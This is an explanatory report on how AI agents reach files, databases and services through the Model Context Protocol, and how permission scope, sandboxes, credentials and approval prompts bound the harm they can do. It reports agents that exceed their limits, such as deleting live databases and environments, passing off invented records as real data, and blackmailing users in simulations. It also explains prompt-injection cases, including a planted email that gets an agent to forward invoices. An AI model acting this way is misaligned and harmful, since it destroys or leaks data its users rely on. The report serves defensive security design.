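# What AI agents can do with access to files, databases, terminals and remote services, and how permissions limit the damage

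## How agents are connected to files, databases, terminals and online services

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, with some independence from the person who set the task. A tool is a named function that the model can invoke, such as "read this file" or "send this email". With the right tools, agents edit source code, query company databases, operate web browsers and make payments. The model itself only takes in and produces text, so a tool call is a short piece of structured text containing the name of a function and the values to pass to it. An ordinary program reads that text and runs the function. What an agent can do to a file or an account therefore depends mostly on that program, the rights it runs with, and the passwords or keys it holds.

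The application around the model, such as Claude Desktop, the coding tool Cursor or the editor Visual Studio Code, is called the host. It stores the conversation, sends text to the model, checks the output for tool calls and passes them on, sometimes after asking the user for approval.

Most public tools now connect to hosts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer who writes a calendar connector, for example, can offer it to every host that supports the protocol. Anthropic later donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation. The current revision is dated 2026-07-28, and the Model Context Protocol roadmap (2026) lists the next for the end of March 2027. When the July revision came out, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) reported close to half a billion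 monthly downloads of the main developer kits. This figure doesn't measure the number of users, because automated builds download the same kit repeatedly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a better indication of use, reporting that Claude's directory lists over 950 MCP servers and that millions of people use them every day.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol. Many MCP servers are small programs that run on the user's own laptop rather than in a data centre. The host creates a separate component, called an MCP client, to communicate with each server. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and handling the user's consent. Under the same design, a server should not have access to the whole conversation or to the other servers. The host keeps the full history and combines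 what the servers return.

### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a user has connected a folder of invoices to a host and asks the agent for the March total. Before the user types anything, the host reads a configuration file that names the servers to use. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) found this arrangement in 85.2% of the 1,723 applications they examined in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*. The host starts the file server, and the client requests a list of its tools. Each entry in the list holds a name, a schema that sets out the inputs (here, the path of a file) and usually a plain-language description. An entry may also carry annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" that the server's developer supplies and that a host should not take on trust. The host adds the list to the model's context, the text from which the model works.

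When the request arrives, the model processes it along with the tool descriptions and produces a call containing the name of the file-reading tool and the path of the first invoice. The host intercepts the call and may show the user an approval prompt. The client then sends the call to the server, the server's code asks the operating system to open the file, and the operating system checks whether the server's process may read it. This is the first point at which any program touches the invoice. The server returns the invoice's text to the client, the host adds it to the context, and the model produces either an answer or the next call. A long task can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

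For a database, the server sends a query to the database program, which checks the accompanying login and then reads or changes the records. For an online service, the server sends a request over the network, and the service checks a token. For a terminal, the tool starts another program, which then acts with its own rights. In all these cases, the receiving system normally has no information that a language model was involved. It receives a request under a user's name and checks what that user is allowed to do.

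The model, not the user, chooses which tools to call. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The protocol does not specify how to involve the user, and Majeed and colleagues note that application developers have no shared conventions for human oversight.

Errors also go back to the model. If a call fails because a date has the wrong format, the host should pass on the error message so that the model can correct the call and try again. This makes agents much more useful, but it also means that an agent refused access to one file may try another way to get the same information.

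### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's machine. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the standard input and output channels. A subprocess ordinarily inherits the rights of the program that launched it. Since the user started the host, the server normally runs with the user's rights and can open any file the user can.

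The tool list defines what the model may request, but it doesn't restrict the server's own code. A local server whose only tool looks up the weather could still read the user's private keys in the background if its author wrote it to do so. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore treats a local server as downloaded software that may be malicious, and advises hosts to launch it in a sandbox, where the operating system limits the files, programs and network addresses it can use. The protocol doesn't require this either.

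A remote server runs on someone else's computer and receives each call as an HTTP request, the kind of message that web browsers send. It has no automatic access to the user's disk. The Model Context Protocol documentation contrasts the remote server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, with a file server on the user's own machine. What a remote server can do for the agent depends on the access token, a string that proves the user authorised the connection. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send the token with every request and the server to check that the token was meant for it. The July revision tightened several of these rules, but support for authorization remains optional, so a remote server can comply with the protocol and still accept calls from anyone.

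A server can run on the user's computer and still act on a remote service. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of RedisInsight, a software project whose configuration file names a GitHub server package. GitHub is an online service where developers store and discuss code. The package runs locally and has tools to read an issue, fetch a file and open a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Local servers take their credentials from the environment, the settings that a program receives when it starts. A single process can therefore have both the user's rights on the computer and a token for the user's account on a remote service.

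Hosts also have built-in tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run terminal commands without an MCP server. The host's own process, or a command it starts, does the work. MCP's rules don't apply to these tools, but as with any server, it matters which program accesses the file or account, and with whose rights and credentials.

### Mistaken, misled and compromised agents

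A connection carries a harmful call just as readily as a useful one, and harmful calls come about in different ways.

An agent can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. For example, a user might ask it to clear out old test records, and it runs the deletion on the live database. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites cases in which agents in commercial use deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

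A misled agent follows instructions that an attacker planted in something it read. For example, a user asks for a summary of the day's email, and one message contains instructions for any AI assistant reading it to forward recent invoices to an outside address. The agent forwards them. The attacker hasn't broken into anything, the server delivered the email correctly, and the call to send the invoices looks like any other call.

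An attacker who compromises an agent chooses its tool calls. For example, malicious code running inside the host application can send calls over all the connections the user set up, without going through the model.

The technique used to mislead the agent is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent will read so that it follows them as if they came from its user. The planted text can be in a web page, a calendar invitation or a comment in a code file. Prompt injection works because, in the loop described above, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls all reach the model as text in one context. Hosts can mark where each part came from, and developers can train models to ignore instructions in the wrong places, but telling instructions apart from other text still depends on the model, which can get it wrong.

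Stein, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, says an agent is more likely to encounter planted instructions if it browses the open web or uses other general-purpose tools. What those instructions can make it do also depends on its tools. An agent that can only search may give its user a false answer, but if it can also send email or cryptocurrency, the same instructions can cost money. Stein cites criminals who have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

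These failures differ in how much of the agent's access they are likely to use. A mistake usually affects whatever the agent was working on. An attacker who plants text has to get it past a model that may well ignore it, an obstacle that an attacker who controls the calls doesn't face. Stein groups misalignment, where an agent pursues ends its user did not want, with mistakes, and notes that misaligned agents have blackmailed their users in simulations. But "mistaken" seems the wrong word for an agent that works against its user on purpose. For judging how much harm its permissions would allow, a misaligned agent belongs nearer to the compromised agent, even though there is no attacker.

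### What the public tools let agents do

How much this matters in practice depends on whether agents mostly read things or change them. Stein's March 2026 study is the main attempt to measure that. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, collected from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, sorted the tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read data, as a web search does. Reasoning tools analyse data or plan. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing files, sending messages, clicking buttons or moving money. Fourteen human validators labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

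Of the published tools, 51% are for perception and 36% for action. Stein estimated usage from monthly downloads of the servers that developers install from two large package registries. By this estimate, the share of action tools in use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and from 21% to 71% among servers from registered companies. The November 2024 figures are weak evidence because MCP was released that month and there was hardly anything to download, but the February 2026 figures are harder to dismiss.

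Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Payments account for a small share, but the number of servers that can execute them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Stein also separated narrow-purpose tools, which reach one constrained environment such as a single company's service, from general-purpose tools, which can control a browser or run arbitrary code. The general-purpose share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and 94% of the downloads of general-purpose servers involved the ability to act. Agents seem to be gaining the ability to change things largely through tools whose effects are hard to list in advance. For example, the worst use of a tool that transfers cryptocurrency is obvious, while a tool that controls a browser can do nearly anything its user could do in the browser. Human agreement with the model's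 labels was lower for this distinction, at 72%, so the nine-point rise is less certain than the shift towards action.

All the usage figures count downloads, so they include servers that were installed but never used, and they don't show how often agents call a tool. Stein credited each download to every tool on the server, so one download of a browser server with twenty action tools adds twenty to the action column. The figures also leave out remote servers that need no installation and the ready-made connectors that people add to chatbots. Stein thinks they may mostly show what developers are trying out. A partial check supports this concern. In Smithery's usage counts, which include remote servers, IT tools had 80% of the use, compared with 90% in the download figures.

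Newer counts are larger. Tounoussi and colleagues' dataset, frozen in June 2026, contains 78,302 candidate servers and 284,845 tool records, though the same tool can appear twice, once from a directory and once from a live test. For *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) collected 368,754 listings from 17 marketplaces, reduced them to 124,267 distinct projects, and extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code. They place 85% of those tools outside software development, whereas Stein places 67% inside it. Part of the gap probably comes from the wider collection and part from the categories, since Stein sorted tools by the occupational task they support and Tang and colleagues by the operation they perform. Both figures are shares of published tools, so they are weak evidence of how much each kind of tool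 is used.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that most published MCP servers cannot simply be launched, and that in the largest effort to get them working, researchers could test 37,288 of the 64,611 servers collected after automated repair. The catalogues therefore overstate what an agent could call today. They also omit tools that are built into hosts or that companies write for their own use, and there is no public count of either.

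## What permission scope is, and where it is enforced

Before an agent can work on real data, someone has to give it access, such as a folder, a database login or a token for an online service. Each act of giving access is a grant, and its permission scope is the set of operations and objects that it allows as written. In the scope "Read the files in the invoices folder", the operation is reading and the objects are the files. Scopes are usually easy to look up, but it is much harder to work out what an agent can bring about with them.

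Suppose an agent may edit only one file, a short backup script. Every night a scheduler runs the script from an account that can read and delete everything on the machine. Although the agent's scope is narrow, the scheduler will carry out whatever the agent writes into the script with that account's full rights, so one bad line could wipe the disk. No program breaks a rule, because the operating system allows a permitted edit and the scheduler runs the file an administrator told it to run.

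An agent's authority is everything it can bring about with the access it has been granted, including through other programs and credentials it can reach. The distinction between permission and authority comes from research on object capabilities, a design in which a program can affect only the objects it holds references to. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) uses "permission" for what a program may do to objects it can access directly, and "authority" for the effects it can cause directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, a program called Alice has permission to read a password file and a program called Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file without the permission, even though the file's settings list only Alice.

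Authority is hard to check because it depends on how other programs behave. A cautious auditor can assume that every program passes on whatever it can, which gives a safe upper limit, but often one too high to be useful. Miller and Shapiro point out that an auditor who knows how some of the programs behave can make a tighter estimate. For example, if the scheduler refuses any script that an administrator hasn't signed, the agent's authority is small again, even though its permission hasn't changed.

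### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

The standard advice for limiting damage is the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*). This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Miller and Shapiro note that the rule could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. To limit damage, the rule has to restrict authority, because the agent with the backup script has about as little permission as possible and still has authority over the whole machine.

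Most computers make the rule hard to follow because their programs run with ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines this as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. On Unix systems, a program can ask to open a file without presenting a credential for that file, and the operating system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. A local MCP server installed for the invoices folder can therefore usually also open the user's tax returns.

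An alternative is to give a program files that are already open. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. `cp` receives two file names as text and opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the user can have the shell (the program that reads typed commands) open both files first and hand them over. `cat` then needs access only to those two files, although in practice Unix still runs it with all the user's rights. An MCP file tool usually works like `cp`. The model supplies a path as text, and the server looks it up using its own rights.

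This way of working has a known failure. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it the right to write in that directory, which also held the billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had the right to write in that directory.

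The compiler, which was the deputy, had some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, but it could not specify to the operating system which to use. Tymshare's staff added a way for it to choose between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy's preferred fix is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer with no right to the billing file would then have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

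AI agents can fail in the same way. Suppose a company connects its assistant to the personnel database with a login that can read every record, and a junior employee asks for a colleague's salary. The database checks the assistant's login and returns the figure. Hardy's fix works here, because the assistant could use the employee's own access instead. It helps less when an agent is misled. If a planted email tells an agent to forward invoices, the user has given the agent both access to the mailbox and the right to send, so every access right is legitimate and the agent itself chooses the wrong one to use.

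### Five places to set a limit

People can limit an agent at five layers: the list of tools, the checks on their arguments, the rights of the server's process, the rights of the credential, and the approval prompt.

The simplest limit is the list of tools. If the host never offers a delete tool, the model can't call one. The server can also leave tools out. The July 2026 specification of the Model Context Protocol lets a server tailor its list to the request's token, so that a user with read-only access sees only tools that read. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its own server, and about 17% of users had switched it on when the Model Context Protocol project discussed it in a March 2026 blog post. A general-purpose tool such as a terminal defeats this limit, because an agent can use it to delete files without a delete tool. A caller can also ignore the list. For example, malicious code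 in the host can call a tool that the model never saw, and the call will go through unless the server checks again when it arrives.

The server's code is responsible for checking arguments. A file server might accept a path inside the invoices folder and reject every other path. The specification requires servers to validate all inputs, but how well they do so depends on their code. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a blog-publishing server that passes unchecked input to commands on the user's machine, so a crafted value can cause other commands to run. Validating each value before it reaches the command would fix this.

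A server can also check the wrong thing. Some servers give the model an identifier for something they store between calls, such as a shopping basket, and the model includes it in each later call. Under the protocol's guidance, knowing the identifier should not be enough to grant access, so a server that requires login should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. Without this check, anyone who learns the identifier can use someone else's basket.

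The operating system limits what the server's process can do, through the account it runs under or a sandbox around it. This limit holds even if the server's own checks have bugs or its author is malicious. But a server that runs under the user's account has very broad rights. Even when its rights are narrow, an agent's actions can have effects beyond them through another program, as the backup script shows.

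An online service or database checks the agent's login or token and refuses any request that credential doesn't allow, whatever has happened on the user's computer. A read-only database login blocks deletions whether the agent is mistaken, misled or compromised. The usual weakness is that the credential allows too much. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of tools that can retrieve any record from Salesforce, a customer database, when they need only one type. It also describes how access accumulates as new features request more permissions and nobody revokes them when a feature is removed. An agent can also bypass the limit if it can read a more powerful credential, such as an administrator's password in a configuration file.

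The approval prompt lets the user approve or reject a single call. The host enforces it by holding the call until the user answers. This protection fails if the user approves out of habit, and it is absent if the host never asks. MCP doesn't require hosts to ask. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits for building agents. In their default settings, 32 had no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications.

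If the host supports a feature called elicitation, a server can also ask the user a question, which the host relays. Yao and colleagues estimated from a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation of any kind (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). Destructive tools here include those that send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Some server developers leave confirmation out because they expect the host to handle it. This is the stated reason why one server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default.

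Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without enforced human approval. The figure fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, whose behaviour they took from the documentation. Both figures weight every application equally, regardless of how many people use it, so they don't measure the share of real deletions that run without approval.

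### Why a limit has to sit outside the model

One test in the same study shows how a stated limit can fail to restrict an agent. Yao and colleagues built a small server with a tool that deletes notes, and asked agents on several hosts to delete a note called "old draft". In one version, the tool refused to run unless the call included a confirmation flag, but the flag was one of the arguments that the model fills in. On all five hosts that let the call through without a prompt, the model set the flag itself and the tool deleted the note.

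In another version, the tool ran only after a person had answered a question through elicitation. Four of those five hosts couldn't relay the question, so the server refused to run the tool. The fifth showed the user a form, and the note stayed where it was. The task was the same and the model was just as ready to carry it out, but this version blocked the action because the answer had to come from outside the model.

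An instruction such as "never delete anything" has the same weakness as the flag, since it is text for the model to follow. It is still worth writing because it probably prevents some mistakes. If planted text misleads the agent, the instruction competes with that text. If an attacker has compromised the agent, the instruction does nothing, because the attacker's calls need not pass through the model. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that mechanisms that prevent accidents are often essential, but have little value as protection if someone can deliberately bypass them. To protect the invoices from all three kinds of failure, a user has to make sure that no process or credential the agent can use allows it to delete them.

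### Tool annotations

Since March 2025, an MCP server's author has been able to attach four labels to each tool to describe how risky it is. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines these labels and the value a host should assume when one is missing.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, not only add | True |
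| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The defaults describe the worst case. A tool without labels is treated as if it can destroy data, does more harm if called twice and has contact with the outside world. For a host that follows these defaults, an annotation can only reduce caution. Marking a tool as destructive changes nothing because the host should already assume it is, but marking it as read-only may remove an approval prompt, which a malicious server's developer would want.

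The label names end in "hint" because nothing guarantees that a label matches what the code does. A tool labelled read-only can still delete files. Under the definitions, a host should therefore never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server. Plain-language tool descriptions can also misstate what the code does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that hosts disable or avoid tools that don't behave as described.

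MCP's developers disagreed from the start about whether such labels were worth having. According to the project's March 2026 post, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, said the labels would be very useful if a host could trust them, but asked what a host could do with labels it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. As a compromise, the specification treats every label as a hint and lets each host decide how much weight to give it.

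The post makes a reasonable case for keeping the labels. A company that runs its own servers knows who wrote the labels and can base rules on them. A program that applies security rules can also combine labels with other evidence, so no single label has to be right. But the maintainers are wary of adding more. Jonathan Hefner objected to an early draft of one later proposal, saying it wasn't clear what a host would do differently with the new labels. Developers of autonomous agents tend to find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want a richer set of labels. The post agrees with the sceptics on enforcement and says anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox.

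In practice, few hosts act on the labels. Yao and colleagues found that labelling a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of their 41 hosts, which either prompted the user regardless of the label or never prompted at all. One exception was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, which uses the labels to decide when to prompt. Even a host that used them all would get little detail. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry and found that the labels were widely used, but only as coarse hints about a single call. They can't fully express, for example, whether a later call can undo an action.

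The labels would matter more if hosts followed the cautious defaults. Yao and colleagues calculated that if every application prompted for all tools except those marked read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs with no approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. The gain comes from prompting for unlabeled tools and tools marked destructive, which most of these applications now run without asking. Under this rule, only labels that mark a tool as safe make a difference, and they prevent few prompts. Among tools that turned out to be harmless, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The remaining 5.4% with no approval are destructive tools labeled as safe. Yao and colleagues assumed honest servers, so the true figure could be higher if malicious authors labeled destructive tools as safe to avoid prompts.

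### Do servers have more access than they need?

People often say that MCP servers are over-privileged, meaning that they have more access than their work requires. A July 2025 study by Li and colleagues was an early large-scale attempt to examine this. They scanned the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from MCP Market, a public directory, for functions on a prepared list of sensitive operations, leaving out third-party libraries. Network functions appeared in 1,438 applications (56%), system functions such as starting another program in 1,237 (48%), and file functions in 613 (24%). Only 25 used the functions on the list that work directly with memory.

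Li and colleagues conclude that MCP applications frequently have excessive privileges. The better evidence for this is that local servers normally start with all the user's rights. The paper's counts of servers that use particular functions can't establish it, because a server may need the functions it uses. A weather server has to use the network, and a server for the version-control program Git has to start Git. The counts can also miss excess access. A weather server that can read all the user's files has far more access than it needs, but it would not be among the 613 servers with file functions if its code never opens a file.

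The paper's own table suggests that popular servers are more likely to use dangerous functions, although the paper reports the opposite. Among servers with at most ten GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, 45% used system functions and 20% used file functions, compared with 91% and 62% of those with 1,001 to 10,000 stars. The table's totals add up to 2,562, so it appears to count servers rather than function calls, and the unpopular group looks worse mainly because it is so large. The most likely reason for the higher shares among popular projects is that they are bigger and do more, which again says little about whether they hold more access than they need.

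*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a newer program, mcp-sec-audit, that checks servers in two ways. It searches their Python code and tool descriptions for suspicious patterns. It also runs each server in an isolated container, sends it test inputs, including hostile ones, and records which files, programs and network addresses the server uses. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the pattern search flagged two, because the other seven were written in JavaScript, which it couldn't read. Running the servers flagged all nine.

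That result is less impressive than it sounds because the test included no harmless servers, so it doesn't show how often the program raises a false alarm. Five of the JavaScript servers, with flaws as different as outdated packages and a misleading name, received exactly the same risk score of 60.7. This suggests that the monitor detected something they had in common, perhaps just the normal start-up of a JavaScript program. Despite the paper's title, mcp-sec-audit detects what a server can do, but not whether it needs to. It is more useful as an inventory that a person can compare with the server's purpose. For a server that reads local reports, for example, it recommends restricting which directories the server can see.

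Measuring over-privilege properly means comparing the permissions granted with the permissions required. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) does this for 789 serverless applications, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Developers had granted them 538,390 permissions, and the analysis found that they required 1,896. Wildcards, single entries that allow a whole family of operations, inflate the number granted. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, and 47.7% had more than they needed.

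The comparison works because a serverless application does a fixed job, and you can tell from its code which permissions the job uses. The permissions an agent needs depend on what its user asks for next. Adding up invoices takes one folder, while sorting out a tax return might take email, bank records and several years of files. Li and colleagues raise this as an open problem, since MCP applications serve such general purposes that it is hard to set the right boundaries in advance. You can learn from logs of past tool calls which permissions an agent has never used, but not which ones its next task will need.

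## The worst realistic outcome, and the case for limiting it by permissions

People usually grant an agent more access than any single task uses, because its next task is hard to predict. To judge whether the extra access is acceptable, they need a measure of the harm it makes possible. The measure permissions affect most directly is the worst realistic outcome, which is the greatest harm the agent could do with its actual authority, assuming the systems around it have no further unknown flaws.

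An outcome is realistic if the agent has the means to cause it, however unlikely it seems. If the agent's login can delete the customer records, then their deletion is a realistic outcome. So is any harm that depends on a known flaw nobody has fixed. A harm that depends on an undiscovered bug, such as one that lets a process escape its sandbox, belongs instead to the worst imaginable outcome. The worst imaginable outcome is little help in choosing which permissions to grant, because if any program may contain a bug that gives control of the whole machine, it is the same for reading one folder as for using a terminal.

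Expected loss is an average, calculated by multiplying the severity of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. A more reliable model lowers the expected loss because it fails less often, but the worst realistic outcome stays the same until someone changes what the agent can reach.

### What makes one outcome worse than another

An agent can disclose, change or destroy data, interrupt a service, spend money, or make commitments to outside parties. The severity of each harm depends on how far it spreads and whether anyone can undo it.

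Disclosure is usually the hardest damage to undo. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but it can't make a patient's diagnosis private again once strangers have read it. It can restore deleted data if it has a copy the agent couldn't reach. Silent changes are sometimes worse than deletion, because by the time anyone notices, the backups contain the error too. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a survey of incidents for the data-security company Cyera, lists 23 such silent failures, including agents that passed off invented records as real data.

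An interrupted service can be restored, but its customers don't get the lost hours back. Halamish and Tokarev describe a case in which an agent troubleshooting at Amazon Web Services decided to delete and recreate part of a live environment, and cost-analysis systems were down for roughly 13 hours. Agents can also lose a company money by transferring it or by running up usage charges. Another agent got stuck in a loop and made 2.3 million calls to an online service over a weekend. A commitment that an agent makes by mistake, such as a confirmed order or an email promising a refund, may still bind the company.

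How far a harm spreads depends on who else relies on the thing the agent touched. A wrong price in a shared database ends up on every invoice that uses it. Harm can spread more widely still, according to Stein, because many agents run on the same model, and one faulty update to it could cause the same failure in all of them at once.

Combining these dimensions into one number requires someone to judge how much each matters. A hospital would probably accept a day without its booking system to avoid leaking a hundred patient records, while an online shop might find the outage worse than leaking a hundred delivery addresses. Writing down the worst case under each dimension is therefore safer than looking for a single worst event.

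### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm's agent files 10,000 invoices a year, and its login also gives it access to the customer records and their backups.

| Invented figures | Misfiled invoice | Records and backups deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per task | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Expected number per year | 200 | 0.02 |
| Cost of each | £20 | £1,000,000 |
| Expected loss per year | £4,000 | £20,000 |

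The staff correct about four misfiled invoices a week and would probably call misfiling the agent's main fault, but deletion accounts for five sixths of the expected loss. Testing wouldn't reveal this either, because a trial of 1,000 tasks would produce about 20 misfiled invoices but have only a 1 in 500 chance of showing the deletion.

If the firm buys a better model that halves both rates, its expected loss falls from £24,000 to £12,000 a year, but it can still lose a million pounds in a single failure. If it instead keeps the old model and gives the agent a login that can't touch the backups, staff can restore deleted records for perhaps £10,000. The expected loss then falls to £4,200 a year, and no single failure costs more than £10,000.

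The weak point in this calculation is the chance of 1 in 500,000, which the firm has no practical way to measure. If the true chance is a tenth of that, the expected loss from deletion is only £2,000, half the loss from misfiling. The £1,000,000 cost is easier to defend, because the firm can check what the login can delete and estimate what losing it would cost.

### Recording the worst outcome of a grant

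A table with one row for each grant is a practical way to record all this. The table here covers the invoices folder, a mailbox and the nightly backup script. Each row assumes that the agent has no other grant.

| Grant | What it allows | Worst if mistaken | Worst if misled | Worst if compromised | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoices folder | Opening every file in it | The agent reports a wrong total and the user acts on it | The agent gives the user an attacker's bank details for a payment | The attacker copies every invoice | A wrong answer, if someone notices before paying; copied invoices stay copied |
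| Read and send the user's email | Reading the whole mailbox and writing as the user | The agent sends a confidential thread to the wrong client | The agent forwards private messages to the attacker | The attacker copies the mailbox, resets the user's other passwords and writes to the user's contacts | Passwords and accounts, but no message that has already gone out |
| Edit the nightly backup script | Changing a file that runs with full rights | A bad line wipes the disk | A planted line copies the disk to the attacker and then wipes it | The attacker runs any program with full rights | Files with a copy that the machine can't reach, but nothing disclosed |

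The worst realistic outcome is the entry for the compromised agent. The entry for a mistake is usually milder. In the backup script row, however, a mistaken agent would do about as much damage as an attacker, which is a good reason to withdraw that grant.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises system designers to assume that prompt injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. The model may refuse part of what the planted text asks for, but the article advises against relying on this.

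### The argument for limiting authority

The case for using permissions to limit harm has three premises:

1. Agents make mistakes, and agents that read text from outside are sometimes misled.
2. Training and instructions don't bring either rate down to zero.
3. An agent can't do what lies outside its authority, whatever anyone tells it.

The agent's authority therefore determines the worst outcome. The third premise limits the harm, and the other two give reason to think that an agent could get near that limit, so a user can't rely on the model's good behaviour to keep the worst case lower. Stein similarly says that the model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and its tools determine whether the misbehaviour does any harm.

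### How often agents cause harm

Few people would deny the first premise, but the evidence on how often agents do damage is poor. Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and forums where engineers discuss failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out and group cases in which an agent had damaged an organisation, then reviewed the results by hand. That left 344 cases, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

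The numbers are not entirely consistent. One passage describes the 188 as cases without an attacker and another as cases that affected corporate production systems, while the three categories of harm add up to 218. Three entries each involve a bill of $47,000, so the same incident may be counted more than once. In some cases it is doubtful that an agent did anything. The Sears chatbot, for example, is listed because customer records in the system behind it were openly accessible. Other cases rest on one user's complaint. In one of these, a user reported asking Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency trade and said it moved nearly all of their balance (about 1,446 USDT, a currency pegged to the dollar) into another of their accounts. Cyera also sells security products, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

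The count may also be too low, because companies seldom publicise a failure they can fix quietly. Halamish and Tokarev believe they have seen only a fraction of the total. Their collection contains 65 deletions, including the loss of the software company PocketOS's production database, and 22 exposures of data or secrets. Deletions may outnumber exposures partly because a deleted database is hard to hide from customers. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases in the first eleven months of 2025 and a steep rise from December, which could come from more agents, more reporting or both.

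Nobody can turn 188 cases into a rate without knowing how many agents were in use. But the first premise depends only on whether agents have done serious damage when no one was attacking them, and the collection has enough solid cases to show that they have.

Surveys produce more dramatic figures. Kiteworks' *AI Agents* cites April 2026 research by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Token Security, in which 65% of organisations had experienced at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the past year. An organisation is included in that 65% whether its incident was trivial or involved the loss of a database, and whether it has one agent or a thousand.

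Data on ordinary use help put the worst case in proportion, although they cover actions rather than harms. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's public API, which other firms' software uses to access its models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

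Most irreversible actions are harmless, such as sending a customer an email that somebody wanted to send. But the true share of irreversible calls could be higher than 0.8%. Claude judged each call from its immediate context, which often didn't show whether a deleted file had a backup or whether a harmless-looking edit was one step in something worse. Anthropic also notes that the sample includes tests and possibly simulated actions, that it over-represents work with many repeated calls, such as editing code, and that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement.

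Even taken at face value, a rate of 0.8% matters for an agent that works for hours. In a task with 500 calls, four would be irreversible if the agent's calls were typical.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

The second premise seems less certain than it did a year ago, because models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. The theoretical reason for doubting that they can ever ignore all of them is a comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such separation, and that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

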